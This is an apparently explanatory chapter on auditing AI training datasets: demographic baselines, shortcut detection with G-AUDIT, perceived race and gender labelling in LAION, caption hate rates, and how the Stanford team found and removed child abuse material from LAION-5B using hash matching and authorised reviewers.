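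Some developers choose a dataset's demographic balance when they build it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million fictional Americans whose characteristics follow the US census. GAP, a test of whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to, was designed with equal numbers of male and female pronouns, but the examples were not equally hard. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* explains that passages about women sometimes contained more names that could confuse the software, because Wikipedia often gives both a maiden and a married name.

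Auditors sometimes use different baselines within a single audit. Kronk compared women's share of Wikidata with 50%, but compared regions with their share of the world's population and sexual orientations with survey results. The absence of women among Wikidata's Catholic priests counts as a severe bias by the 50% standard, even though only men can become Catholic priests. Gadhia and colleagues were more careful. They used US labour statistics as a point of comparison and stated that models need not match them.

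Choosing a reference to measure bias against is easier when a dataset has a defined use. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing a test set with the images that the software will process in practice. A general-purpose language model has no such target population, so auditors of a pretraining corpus should name their reference and ideally report the result against more than one.

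### Small groups and other languages

Audits often leave out rare groups. Stranisci and colleagues analysed a region only if they had at least 50 sentences about it, and 10 of the United Nations' 17 regions qualified. The rule sensibly limits noise, but it excludes the regions that the corpus covers least.

Combining categories such as ethnicity and gender leaves even fewer samples. Suppose 450 of 3,000 samples mention any demographic group, 10% of those mention a particular ethnicity, and half of those concern women. The auditor then has about 22 samples for judging how the data portray women of that ethnicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier avoided this problem only by placing women from many countries in one "post-colonial" category. Stratified sampling helps if the auditor can find the samples that mention the group.

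Word lists made for English can fail badly in other languages. In German, a masculine noun such as "Lehrer" can mean male teachers or teachers in general. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) found this generic use in 8,081 of 10,019 German news texts, so an auditor who counted every masculine noun as a man would greatly overstate how many men appear. The researchers instead grouped the people in each article by pronoun. Women made up 43% of the people but 39% of the mentions, because the articles referred to each man more often. This method would not work in Finnish, which uses the same word for "he" and "she". Díaz and colleagues point out that existing tools favour English and Western data, so the same audit takes more work in other languages.

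### Bias in labels

Auditors of a labelled dataset can also examine how annotators treated each group. Suppose annotators marked 12% of comments about gay people as toxic and 4% of other comments. Either the comments differ in toxicity or the annotators judged them by different standards. The auditor can check by using the earlier word-swap test with new annotators. If changing only the group term changes the labels, these annotators are reacting to the group itself.

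Label rates that differ between groups can be accurate. Doctors may use stigmatising language more often about some groups of patients than others, and a dataset that records this correctly will have unequal label rates. Forcing the rates to match would hide this difference in how doctors write.

Careful annotation can't fix a label that measures the wrong thing. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes an algorithm whose makers used the cost of a patient's care as the label for how much care the patient needed. The algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

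### Shortcuts in medical data

Even when labels are correct, a model can learn to rely on an irrelevant feature that predicts them. *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, a Jerusalem Post article, describes a dataset that combined skin images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic's images often included a ruler for measuring tumours, so a model trained on the dataset could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. Another model had learned to rely on clinicians' pen marks and produced 40% more false positives when they were present.

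Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to find such shortcuts before training. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) described how it works, and *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias in Medical AI* (Whitehead, July 2026) later reported on it. G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or an image's width, two scores.

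**Utility** measures how much an attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between them, which is the average of PMI over every combination of attribute and label:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. Suppose half of the images show cancer, and rulers appear in 80% of the cancer images and 20% of the others. The uncertainty about the label is 1 bit before checking an image for a ruler and 0.72 bits after, so the ruler's utility is the difference, 0.28 bits.

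**Detectability** measures whether a model could find the attribute in the image or text. The researchers train a model to guess the attribute, then calculate the mutual information between its guesses and the true values. If rulers are more common in images of cancer, a model might guess "ruler" merely because it recognises cancer, so in such cases they train separate models on the cancerous and harmless images. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving images a random tag that was more common for cancer, without changing the images. Models still guessed the tag better than chance, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the diagnosis.

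An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both measures and has no medical reason to predict the label. These are the results for ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images, after adjusting for chance:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
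| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Height and width probably reveal which camera or clinic an image came from, and they remained detectable even after the researchers resized and cropped every image. Attributes with such small utility scores could still noticeably harm a model's performance. The researchers added an artificial mark with similar utility to the training images, then reversed its link with cancer in the test images. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random cancerous image above a random harmless one, fell by about 0.2. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

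The zero for skin colour does not mean that a model would work equally well on all patients, because utility measures only whether skin colour predicts the label. A dataset with almost no images of dark skin could also score zero. The result may also not apply to other datasets, since Pavlak and colleagues ranked skin colour as the second most worrying attribute in an earlier set of skin images, after the source of the image.

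G-AUDIT also works on text. In 5,201 passages from medical records labelled for stigmatising language, the doctor's specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. But these attributes overlap, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore still treat patients differently by race or sex.

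Drenkow and colleagues stress that experts have to decide whether an attribute G-AUDIT scores highly is a shortcut or a legitimate clue, as age often is in cancer diagnosis. G-AUDIT also needs labels and a record of each attribute. It could not have found that rulers were a shortcut in ISIC 2019, because the data the team analysed did not record which images contained them. Most pretraining text has neither task labels nor details about the people in it, so auditors would have to add both before using G-AUDIT.

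## Measuring how people appear in image datasets

Captions of web images seldom mention anyone's race, and many don't mention people at all. An auditor who wants to know how many women a dataset shows, or which words accompany pictures of Black people, therefore has to label the images first. With millions of images, this means using software that classifies people by their appearance, so the labels record perceived gender and race rather than how people identify.

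### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues looked for people in every image they could download from LAION-400M. They first used YOLO11, a program that draws a box around each object it detects, and kept every box with a confidence score of at least 0.25 for "person". This low threshold catches more people but also lets in more mistakes. They ended up with 276.8 million boxes. One annotator checked 200 images and found no errors in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.

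The researchers also tested whether the detector missed some groups more than others. One of their test sets was *FACET* (2023), 32,000 images in which expert annotators recorded each person's perceived gender presentation, skin tone and age group. The detector found a slightly higher share of the women and darker-skinned people in FACET, but a slightly higher share of the men and White people in the other test set. These small, opposite gaps are little evidence of a consistent bias.

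They then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. The images are only 256 pixels square, and on boxes below the cutoff a model's gender labels matched human labels less than 90% of the time. Because of the cutoff, the findings leave out many small figures, such as people in the background.

To train a gender classifier, the team had three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, label 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. All three agreed on 73% of the boxes. The team chose 25,000 boxes for each label, nearly all from those on which the three models agreed, and used them to train a smaller model that could process the whole dataset. They had to relax the agreement requirement for "mixed", partly because one of the three models hardly ever gave that answer.

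For race and ethnicity, they started with the images from the caption search described earlier, which used country names and ethnic terms. They kept a box only if all three models agreed on a category and that category matched the search term. This kept 33.5% of boxes for the Black category but only 2.7% for the Latino category. They trained the second classifier on 25,000 boxes per category, plus 25,000 that all three models had labeled unclear. They then ran both classifiers on all 199.9 million people.

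### How far to trust the labels

On boxes held back from training, the classifiers were 97.2% accurate for gender and 87.4% for race or ethnicity. These figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy because the held-back boxes, like the training boxes, were ones on which the models had agreed. They measure how well each classifier reproduces the models' shared answers on the clearest pictures.

The gender classifier scored 95% against human labels on one dataset and 90% on FACET. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower score to errors in FACET's labels. Several other models also disagreed with 10% to 13% of those labels, and some of the labels looked wrong on inspection. Label errors may well explain part of the gap, but the models may also make the same mistakes.

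The most informative check compared the classifier with two people who had labelled the same 648 images by hand. For race or ethnicity, kappa between the classifier and each person averaged 0.638, close to the 0.654 between the two people. With this many images, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.65 would mean agreement on roughly 70% of the images.

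The classifier's labels therefore differed from a person's about as often as two people's labels differed from each other. A much higher score against one person's labels would mostly mean that the classifier had learned that person's labeling habits.

Similar kappas don't show that the classifier's totals are right. Two people might disagree on 30 of 100 images, with the first answering "White" and the second "Latino" in 15 cases, and the reverse in the other 15. They would still count the same number of White people. A classifier might also disagree with the first person on 30 images, but always by answering "unclear" where the person answered "White". Its kappa would be similar, but its count of White people would be 30 lower than the first person's.

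The classifier used the label "unclear" more often than the annotators did, and on the held-back boxes it made this mistake more often for White people than for other groups. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the true share of White people is probably higher than they measured.

The check also doesn't show how the people in the pictures would describe themselves, since two annotators and a classifier can all mislabel someone in the same way. And two annotators can't represent how viewers around the world perceive race.

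The classifier's labels are also less reliable for groups that are rare in the dataset. On the held-back boxes, where every category was equally common, 92% of the boxes labelled Middle Eastern were correct. If only 2% of the people in the dataset looked Middle Eastern and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 62%. It could be even lower, because the held-back boxes were unusually clear.

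### Who appears in LAION-400M

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, so men make up about 55% of the boxes with a single gender label. The rest are unclear or contain people of both genders. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women, so captions usually accompany images of only one gender.

White people appear in about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label, and White people make up at least 56% of the rest. Their overall share would be 28% if none of the unclear boxes showed a White person and close to 80% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the unclear boxes may not have the same racial mix as the others.

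Girrbach and colleagues repeated the count on CC12M, a separate set of 12 million web images, and found a similar composition with a somewhat larger White share. This suggests the skew is not unique to LAION-400M. But they used the same classifiers, so any consistent classifier error would appear in both counts.

### Crime words in captions

To look for association bias, the team retrieved every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "fraud" or "terrorist". They then compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole dataset, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels. They report the relative change:

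Δ = (share of images with crime words / share of all images) − 1

Suppose 5% of all clearly labelled images show Middle Eastern people. We would then expect 50 of every 1,000 images with crime words to show them. If 153 do, Δ = 153/50 − 1 = 2.06, or +206%. The 5% is invented, but the researchers did find a change of +206%.

| Group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
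| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A group that already has a large share of the images has less room to grow, so these percentages don't show that the association is nearly four times as strong for Middle Eastern people as for men. If men appear in 52% of the single-gender images, their share can rise by at most 92%, and a rise of 57% means that they appear in about 82% of those with crime words. A group that starts at 5% could increase twentyfold. The 22% fall for White people also involves many images. If their usual share is 57%, they appear in about 125 fewer of every 1,000 images, which is more than the 103 that Middle Eastern people gain in the example.

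A caption also describes the whole picture, so the person in it may be a police officer, a lawyer or a victim. Some words on the list, such as "battery", "warrant" and "assassin", could match harmless captions about phone accessories, guarantees and video games. "Terrorist" might account for much of the Middle Eastern figure, which an auditor could check by removing the word and recalculating.

The labels may add to the association. The race classifier learned from pictures whose captions contained words such as "Iraq" and "Syria", and many of these were probably news photographs. It could have learned to treat a uniform or a rifle as a sign of Middle Eastern appearance, and crime words are also common in news captions. Manually checking a few hundred of the matching images would show whether this happened. The association still matters for training, and Girrbach and colleagues found that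 similar counts predicted much of the gender bias in models.

Caption tone followed a similar pattern. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The highest figure was 40%, for Middle Eastern people.

The researchers also looked for associations without choosing the words in advance. A vision-language model wrote a description of each boxed person, and another program sorted the descriptions into recurring themes and matched these to a list of 2,392 topics. The researchers used pointwise mutual information to find the topics most strongly associated with each combination of gender and race. Weapons and the military ranked high for Middle Eastern men, markets and natural medicine for Southeast Asian women, and pregnancy and flowers for White women.

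However, the automatic topic names need checking. The topics for Black women included the sport of curling, the hoop in rhythmic gymnastics and the rings in artistic gymnastics, and the researchers summarised the gymnastics topics as a sports theme. The descriptions probably mentioned curly hair, hoop earrings and rings instead. The researchers did catch one such mistake, when "Java (programming language)" came up for Southeast Asian people because of the island of Java.

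### A sample of faces from LAION-5B

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) examines a sample of the larger LAION-5B dataset. The researchers drew about a million image addresses from the cleaned 2024 release, half from its English part and half from its multilingual part. Many links were dead, so they obtained 464,161 images. A face detector found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels. The researchers labelled each face with two off-the-shelf classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace.

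Both classifiers labelled more faces as male than female and 50% to 60% as White, and the ages they assigned were concentrated between 20 and 39. The gender gap was larger with DeepFace, which labelled more than 70% of the faces as male, compared with 57% to 61% for FairFace.

The study gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point for its smaller sample, but this covers only random sampling error. The two classifiers differed by around ten percentage points or more on the same faces, so the choice of classifier affects the results far more than the sample size does. Black women were over-represented according to one classifier and under-represented according to the other.

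FairFace's errors could also inflate the White share. On its own benchmark, it correctly labelled 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of the others. If it had the same accuracy on web faces and labelled 55% of them as White, the true share would be between about 44%, if all the mislabelled non-White faces were labelled White, and about 59%, if none were.

The two audits found the same main pattern. Men make up about 55% of the people with a single gender label in LAION-400M and 57% to 61% of the faces FairFace classified in LAION-5B. White people are the largest group in both datasets, with more than half of the race labels in LAION-400M and 50% to 60% in LAION-5B. Because the teams used different detectors and classifiers, this agreement is better evidence than the CC12M repeat. The audits aren't fully independent, though, since both datasets come from Common Crawl and all the classifiers infer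 gender and race from appearance.

Face detection misses people who have turned away, whose faces are hidden, or whose heads are outside the picture. An earlier project found 50 million faces in LAION-400M, whereas Girrbach and colleagues found four times as many people, even after dropping the smallest bounding boxes. If the missed people differ from those detected, for example because sexual images of women more often crop out the head, counting faces will give the wrong proportions of each group.

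Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also used a third classifier to label facial expressions. They measured associations with Ducher's Z, which avoids the problem of large groups having little room to grow. For a pair that appears together more often than chance predicts, it is

Z = (observed share − expected share) / (largest possible share − expected share)

where each share is the proportion of all faces with both properties. A Z of 0 means no association, and 1 means the strongest that the sizes of the groups allow. Men and anger scored 0.42, and women and happiness 0.19. Applied to the invented shares in the crime-word example, and assuming that crime captions are rarer than either group, the same formula gives about 0.62 for men and 0.11 for Middle Eastern people. This reverses the order given by the relative change. The relative change measures how many times more often a group appears,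 and Z measures how close the association is to its maximum.

The expression results need more caution than the gender and race counts. The classifier classified only 66.4% of its benchmark images correctly, and if its training labels tended to rate men's faces as angrier, it would have learned the same bias. The study's narrow confidence intervals can't reveal such an error, because they come from resampling the same labels.

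A newer audit found a rough gender balance rather than a male majority, while European and North American settings dominated. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) examined a random 5 million images from their own dataset of 103.8 million, about 45% of which came from LAION. They instructed a single vision-language model to describe the visual evidence before choosing a label, and to answer "unknown" if the evidence was too weak.

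Filtering may explain the difference. Aubin and colleagues had removed low-resolution images and, from the largest sources, images that scored low for visual appeal. AI-generated images also make up about 13% of their dataset. But they used a different labelling model and left human checks to future work, so the balance could also come from how they measured it. Running the same model on a sample of the original LAION images would help separate these explanations.

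### The dispute over labelling people by appearance

Both LAION audits use only two genders for individuals. Girrbach and colleagues defend this because a photograph can't show whether someone is non-binary, and because FACET's annotators labelled less than 1% of people as non-binary. Girrbach and colleagues accept that leaving out non-binary people contributes to their erasure, and that labelling by appearance will misgender some people.

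Racial categories are even harder to defend. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained a classifier on each of four face datasets that used the same categories (Black, White, East Asian and South Asian), then compared the classifiers' labels for the same faces. The labels matched consistently for some people and varied for others, so a label such as "South Asian" meant something different in each dataset. Among people labelled White, the labels were most likely to match if the person was blond.

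Khan and Fu also argue that the categories make little sense if taken literally. People in north-east India are South Asian by geography, but some look more like the people annotators label East Asian. Indigenous Americans and people from the Middle East don't clearly fit any of the four categories, and nobody can be placed in two. Girrbach and colleagues use seven categories, which fills some of these gaps, but they still assign each person only one.

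High agreement can also be misleading, because the classifiers may have learned the same stereotype. This is a serious problem for the LAION-400M audit, which trained its race classifier only on people whom three models had put in the same category. The Latino training examples came from the 2.7% of boxes that passed this test. The classifier probably learned to recognise people who look stereotypically Latino, and may label many other Latino people as White or unclear.

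Recording the race of people in these pictures also raises a privacy objection, because they never agreed to have software do this and someone could use the same labels or classifiers for surveillance. A licence to copy a photograph does not cover the consent of the person pictured, but the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that researchers often treat a Creative Commons licence as if it did.

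Girrbach and colleagues share their gender and race labels only on request and with conditions on use. But they publicly release the written descriptions, which often identify someone as a woman or mention Middle Eastern dress. Anyone could recover some of the restricted labels by searching for such phrases.

The main argument for labelling is that nobody can measure a skew between groups without a way to tell the groups apart. Khan and Fu cite a reply to critics who want to abandon racial categories, in which Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers can't ignore race because other people's beliefs about a person's race affect how that person is treated. This argument applies well to image datasets because a model trained on pictures and captions learns from what people look like. Perceived race is therefore a reasonable category for studying what the model might learn.

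This justifies measuring perceived groups, but it doesn't always justify labelling every person. A sample of 80,000 faces is more than enough to estimate the share of men or White people, and an auditor can publish the totals and delete the individual labels. Labelling the whole dataset is easier to justify for rare combinations, such as Southeast Asian people in pictures with crime words, because a sample would contain too few cases.

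### Asking people to describe themselves

Dataset builders can instead ask people to describe themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony's FHIBE, which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured gave their own pronouns and ancestry, consented to this use of their pictures, were paid, and can withdraw at any time without returning the money. Xiang and colleagues argue that guessing race and gender from pictures entrenches stereotypes, can hurt people when the guess is wrong, and makes later results less valid.

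Auditors can use FHIBE, instead of web photographs with guessed labels, to test how well models work for different groups. They could also use it to test their own labelling tools by comparing the tools' labels with what people reported about themselves, and the results so far suggest that this is worth doing. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often misgendered people whose hairstyle was unusual for their gender, such as people with long hair who use "he". RetinaFace, the detector used in the LAION-5B study, found the faces of people who use "she" more reliably than those of people who use "he", partly because it had trouble with bald men. That study may therefore have slightly undercounted men.

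Such a test would probably overstate how well a labelling tool works on web images. People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and centred in the picture, and many models scored higher on it than on web-scraped test sets. A tool that does badly on FHIBE is therefore unlikely to do better on LAION.

Self-reported details can be false, too. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images that they suspected did not show the person who submitted them. They then checked 400 of the remaining people by hand, found 14 online and removed them as well. Higher pay for hard-to-recruit groups may have encouraged people to submit someone else's photographs.

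A consented dataset such as FHIBE also can't be used to measure who appears in LAION, because its makers chose whom to recruit. About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa. Cost would make it hard to replace LAION with a consented dataset for training. Sony paid about $10.75 for each image it collected, plus roughly $450,000 in fixed costs such as quality checks and legal work. At that price per image, 400 million images would cost $4.3 billion.

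Another approach avoids asking people to assign category labels. For *A View From Somewhere* (2023), researchers asked people to judge how similar faces looked and trained a model to predict their answers. They could then derive classifiers for facial attributes from the model without anyone labelling those attributes. But the annotators were a demographically unbalanced group, and the researchers had used inferred demographic labels to choose a varied set of faces. An auditor could use such a model to measure how varied a dataset's faces are, but would still have to name the groups to report that one is missing.

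## Finding sexual, hateful and illegal images

An auditor can look for sexual or hateful material in an image dataset by scoring the pictures, their captions, or both. Pictures of child sexual abuse require another method because viewing or keeping them may be a crime. Researchers compare digital fingerprints of the pictures and leave the viewing to organisations that are legally allowed to do it.

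### Scoring pictures and captions

LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-400M and LAION-5B, built its own classifier for sexual images. It uses each picture's CLIP embedding to score the picture from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). LAION reported an accuracy of 96.1% on 3,000 hand-labelled images. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, object that tests of such filters rely on accuracy alone. The objection is fair, because LAION (2024) later found that only about 3% of LAION-5B scored above 0.45. A classifier that called every picture safe might therefore have been about as accurate on a random sample.

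A nudity score also can't show whether the person in the picture consented. For *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane ran several models over ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs, to estimate people's age and gender and to score sexual content. They used the results to narrow the search, but had to judge the pictures themselves to compile a list of pornographic images, which included pictures taken up people's skirts and voyeuristic beach photographs.

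In 2021 the same two researchers and a colleague audited LAION-400M and found pornography and malign stereotypes. Like other audits before 2023, this one concentrated on the images. In 2023 Birhane and colleagues examined the captions, and compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B.

They used pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each caption separate scores for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Birhane and colleagues counted a caption if any of the three scores exceeded 0.5, and called the result the Hate Content Rate:

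rate = 100 × captions with any score above 0.5 / captions sampled

LAION distributes the datasets as 32 and 128 files, and the researchers drew 100,000 captions from each file.

| Dataset | Captions sampled | Hate Content Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 3.2 million | 0.298% | 0.292% to 0.304% |
| LAION-2B-en | 12.8 million | 0.344% | 0.341% to 0.347% |

They summarised this as an increase of nearly 12%, measured from the top of the first interval to the bottom of the second. The rates themselves differ by 15%.

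### Does more data mean more hate?

Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale exacerbates hateful content. Their samples are large enough to show that the bigger dataset has a higher rate of it, but they can't show that size is the cause because they compared only two datasets, which LAION built differently. LAION keeps an image only if CLIP rates the image and its caption as similar enough, and it lowered the required similarity from 0.30 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for the bigger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and also suggest that LAION may have drawn more heavily on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl.

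They also compared the rates of all 160 files and got extremely small p-values. But the files are random slices of the same two datasets, so this only confirms that the datasets differ.

Anyone with the files could test the filter explanation, because LAION lists the similarity score of every pair. An auditor would recalculate the rate for LAION-2B-en using only pairs that score at least 0.30, and see how much of the gap remains. The number of hateful captions grew from roughly 1.2 million to 8 million, mostly because the dataset is larger. If LAION had collected more pairs from the same source by the same rules, the number would still have grown, but the rate would have stayed about the same.

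It's also doubtful how much of this text is hate speech. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, printed five captions with their scores, and all five would count as hateful. Two are pornographic, and the others are a political headline about illegal immigrants, a joke telling a man to burn his trousers and a slogan on a T-shirt. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated the measurement on captions of people in LAION-400M, many of the captions that scored high for hatefulness turned out to be sexual. The higher rate in LAION-2B-en could therefore partly reflect more pornography. The rates are also so low that wrongly flagging 0.3% of harmless captions would produce the whole result.

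The study is more convincing about the need to check both pictures and captions. In LAION-2B-en, 6.25% of the pictures that LAION's classifier rated unsafe had captions scoring above 0.5 for hatefulness, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But the classifier rated so few pictures unsafe that, by these figures, deleting them all would remove only about 30% of the hateful captions. Birhane and colleagues also found inoffensive pictures with captions describing sexual violence against women, and no image classifier would catch those captions.

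### Matching pictures against known abuse material

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of abuse images so companies can recognise a copy without anyone looking at it. At the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of abuse, analysts review a picture at least three times before listing it. NCMEC shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

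A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, depends on every byte of the file. It almost never matches the wrong picture, but it misses a copy that a website has resized or compressed. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on how the picture looks, so slightly altered copies have similar hashes. The auditor chooses how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

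Matching images against lists of known abuse images cannot find one that nobody has listed yet. To find unlisted images, an auditor needs a classifier trained on confirmed abuse material, which few organisations are allowed to hold. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for such a classifier in November.

### The LAION-5B case

In September 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory began to search LAION-5B, after an outside party had raised concerns about the dataset and got no response. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported the results that December ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material). David Thiel, then the observatory's chief technologist, described the procedure to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

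1. The team took the pictures that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's service fetched and checked the pictures, so the researchers never downloaded them.
2. They passed the addresses of any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could look at the pictures and rule out false matches.
3. They searched the dataset for pictures with embeddings close to those of the confirmed images. This gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
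4. To find unlisted images, they ran a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn on pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.
5. They compared a list of NCMEC's cryptographic hashes with the image fingerprints already in LAION's metadata.

PhotoDNA accepted about five addresses a second by default. Checking all 5.8 billion addresses at that speed would have taken about 37 years, so the team searched where abuse images were most likely.

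The team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The count is a minimum because about 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. If those had led to abuse images as often as the others, the total would be 43% higher. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team found.

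LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M as the report came out. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from journalists only a day earlier, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. But 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such material as early as 2021. LAION had tried to filter it out with a model and keywords such as "underaged", a word that Thiel says people who share these pictures wouldn't use. He thinks LAION could have removed every known image if it had worked with a child-safety organisation from the start.

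LAION used lists of hashes to clean its dataset for Re-LAION-5B, which it released in August 2024. The Canadian centre supplied 14 million hashes, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation 2.2 million and Thiel another 3,114. LAION compared them with hashes it already had of its own images from early 2023, so it didn't have to open any links and could match pictures that had since gone offline. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British list 18 and Thiel's list 1,714. The lists presumably overlap, because the matches total more than the 2,236 links that LAION removed.

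LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. The bound applies only to links to abuse images that these organisations knew about and that the hashes could match. It doesn't cover any altered copies or unlisted images in the dataset.

If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone could have found the abuse material by comparing the cleaned version with the original. LAION therefore also removed pictures that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords, bringing the total removed to about 65 million, or some 29,000 for every illegal match. A stricter version leaves out 176 million, including most of the pornography.

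### Why this audit works differently

Thiel told Hendrix that people outside the authorised bodies aren't legally allowed to search for abuse material, and would have to report any they came across. US law requires companies to report suspected material to NCMEC once they know about it. The law is less clear about a research group that unknowingly stores a thousand illegal pictures among billions, because, as Thiel points out, legislators mostly had deliberate possession in mind. A bill that Senator Cornyn introduced in July 2025 would give AI companies limited protection from liability if they follow official guidance on screening their data.

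Because of these limits, auditors can't check a detector in the usual way, by looking through a sample of unflagged pictures for ones it missed, so they rarely know its recall. They can still act on what they find, since any confirmed picture has to be removed, however rare such pictures are. The Stanford team searched where such pictures were most likely to be instead of sampling at random, so their count can't be used to estimate how many the whole dataset contains.

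False alarms matter less for removal than for reporting. LAION could delete 2,236 links without knowing which were illegal, because losing some harmless pictures made almost no difference to the dataset. But a false report wastes the time of people trying to find abused children.

### Findings in 2025 and 2026

Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models. It removed 1,098,047 possible matches with known child sexual abuse material and reported them to NCMEC in 2025. Human reviewers at Amazon's request later confirmed 4,376 of the matches, and the other 99.6% were false positives.

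An Amazon spokesperson said the company had deliberately chosen a loose matching threshold, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. The tool's specificity was still very high. Even if "billions" means only two billion, it wrongly flagged about one item in 1,800. But abuse images were so rare that its precision, the share of flagged items that were correct, was just 0.4%.

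The reports caused confusion for months. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports that NCMEC received under it in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the press and politicians took these to be reports of AI-generated images. According to Amazon, none of its reports involved such images. The reports also omitted where the pictures came from, so NCMEC could do nothing with them. Amazon has since retracted the false reports and supplied web addresses for the rest.

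Other companies have found abuse material too. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports of such material in AI training data in 2025, excluding Amazon's reports. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg in January that the other companies had made only "a handful" of reports, and NCMEC hasn't explained the difference. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported possible cases. Anthropic said it scans its training data but had not reported any such material from it.

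Researchers had also been using abuse images without knowing it. From 2019, anyone could download NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 pictures for training nudity detectors, on the website Academic Torrents. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, reports nearly 680 known or suspected images of abuse or other harmful material involving minors, including more than 120 images of identified victims. That is about one picture in a thousand, compared with one matched link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. The gap is unsurprising because NudeNet's makers collected nude pictures, and the centre also reviewed images by hand and counted a wider range of material. The centre didn't search for abuse images it didn't already know of, so NudeNet may contain more.

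### Copies and trained models

Removing a dataset from its official page doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. LAION asked people to delete their copies or clean them by removing everything missing from the new version, Re-LAION. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority holds the data. Nobody can therefore check whether people deleted or cleaned their copies.

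Removing links from a dataset doesn't take the images off the web. Child-protection organisations have to ask each website to remove them. NCMEC says websites took an average of 2.6 days to do so in 2025, but the links that Stanford confirmed were still live more than a year after LAION assembled the dataset.

Cleaning a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. The Canadian centre looked at 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that 13 had used the pictures and 29 had used a classifier or model trained on them.

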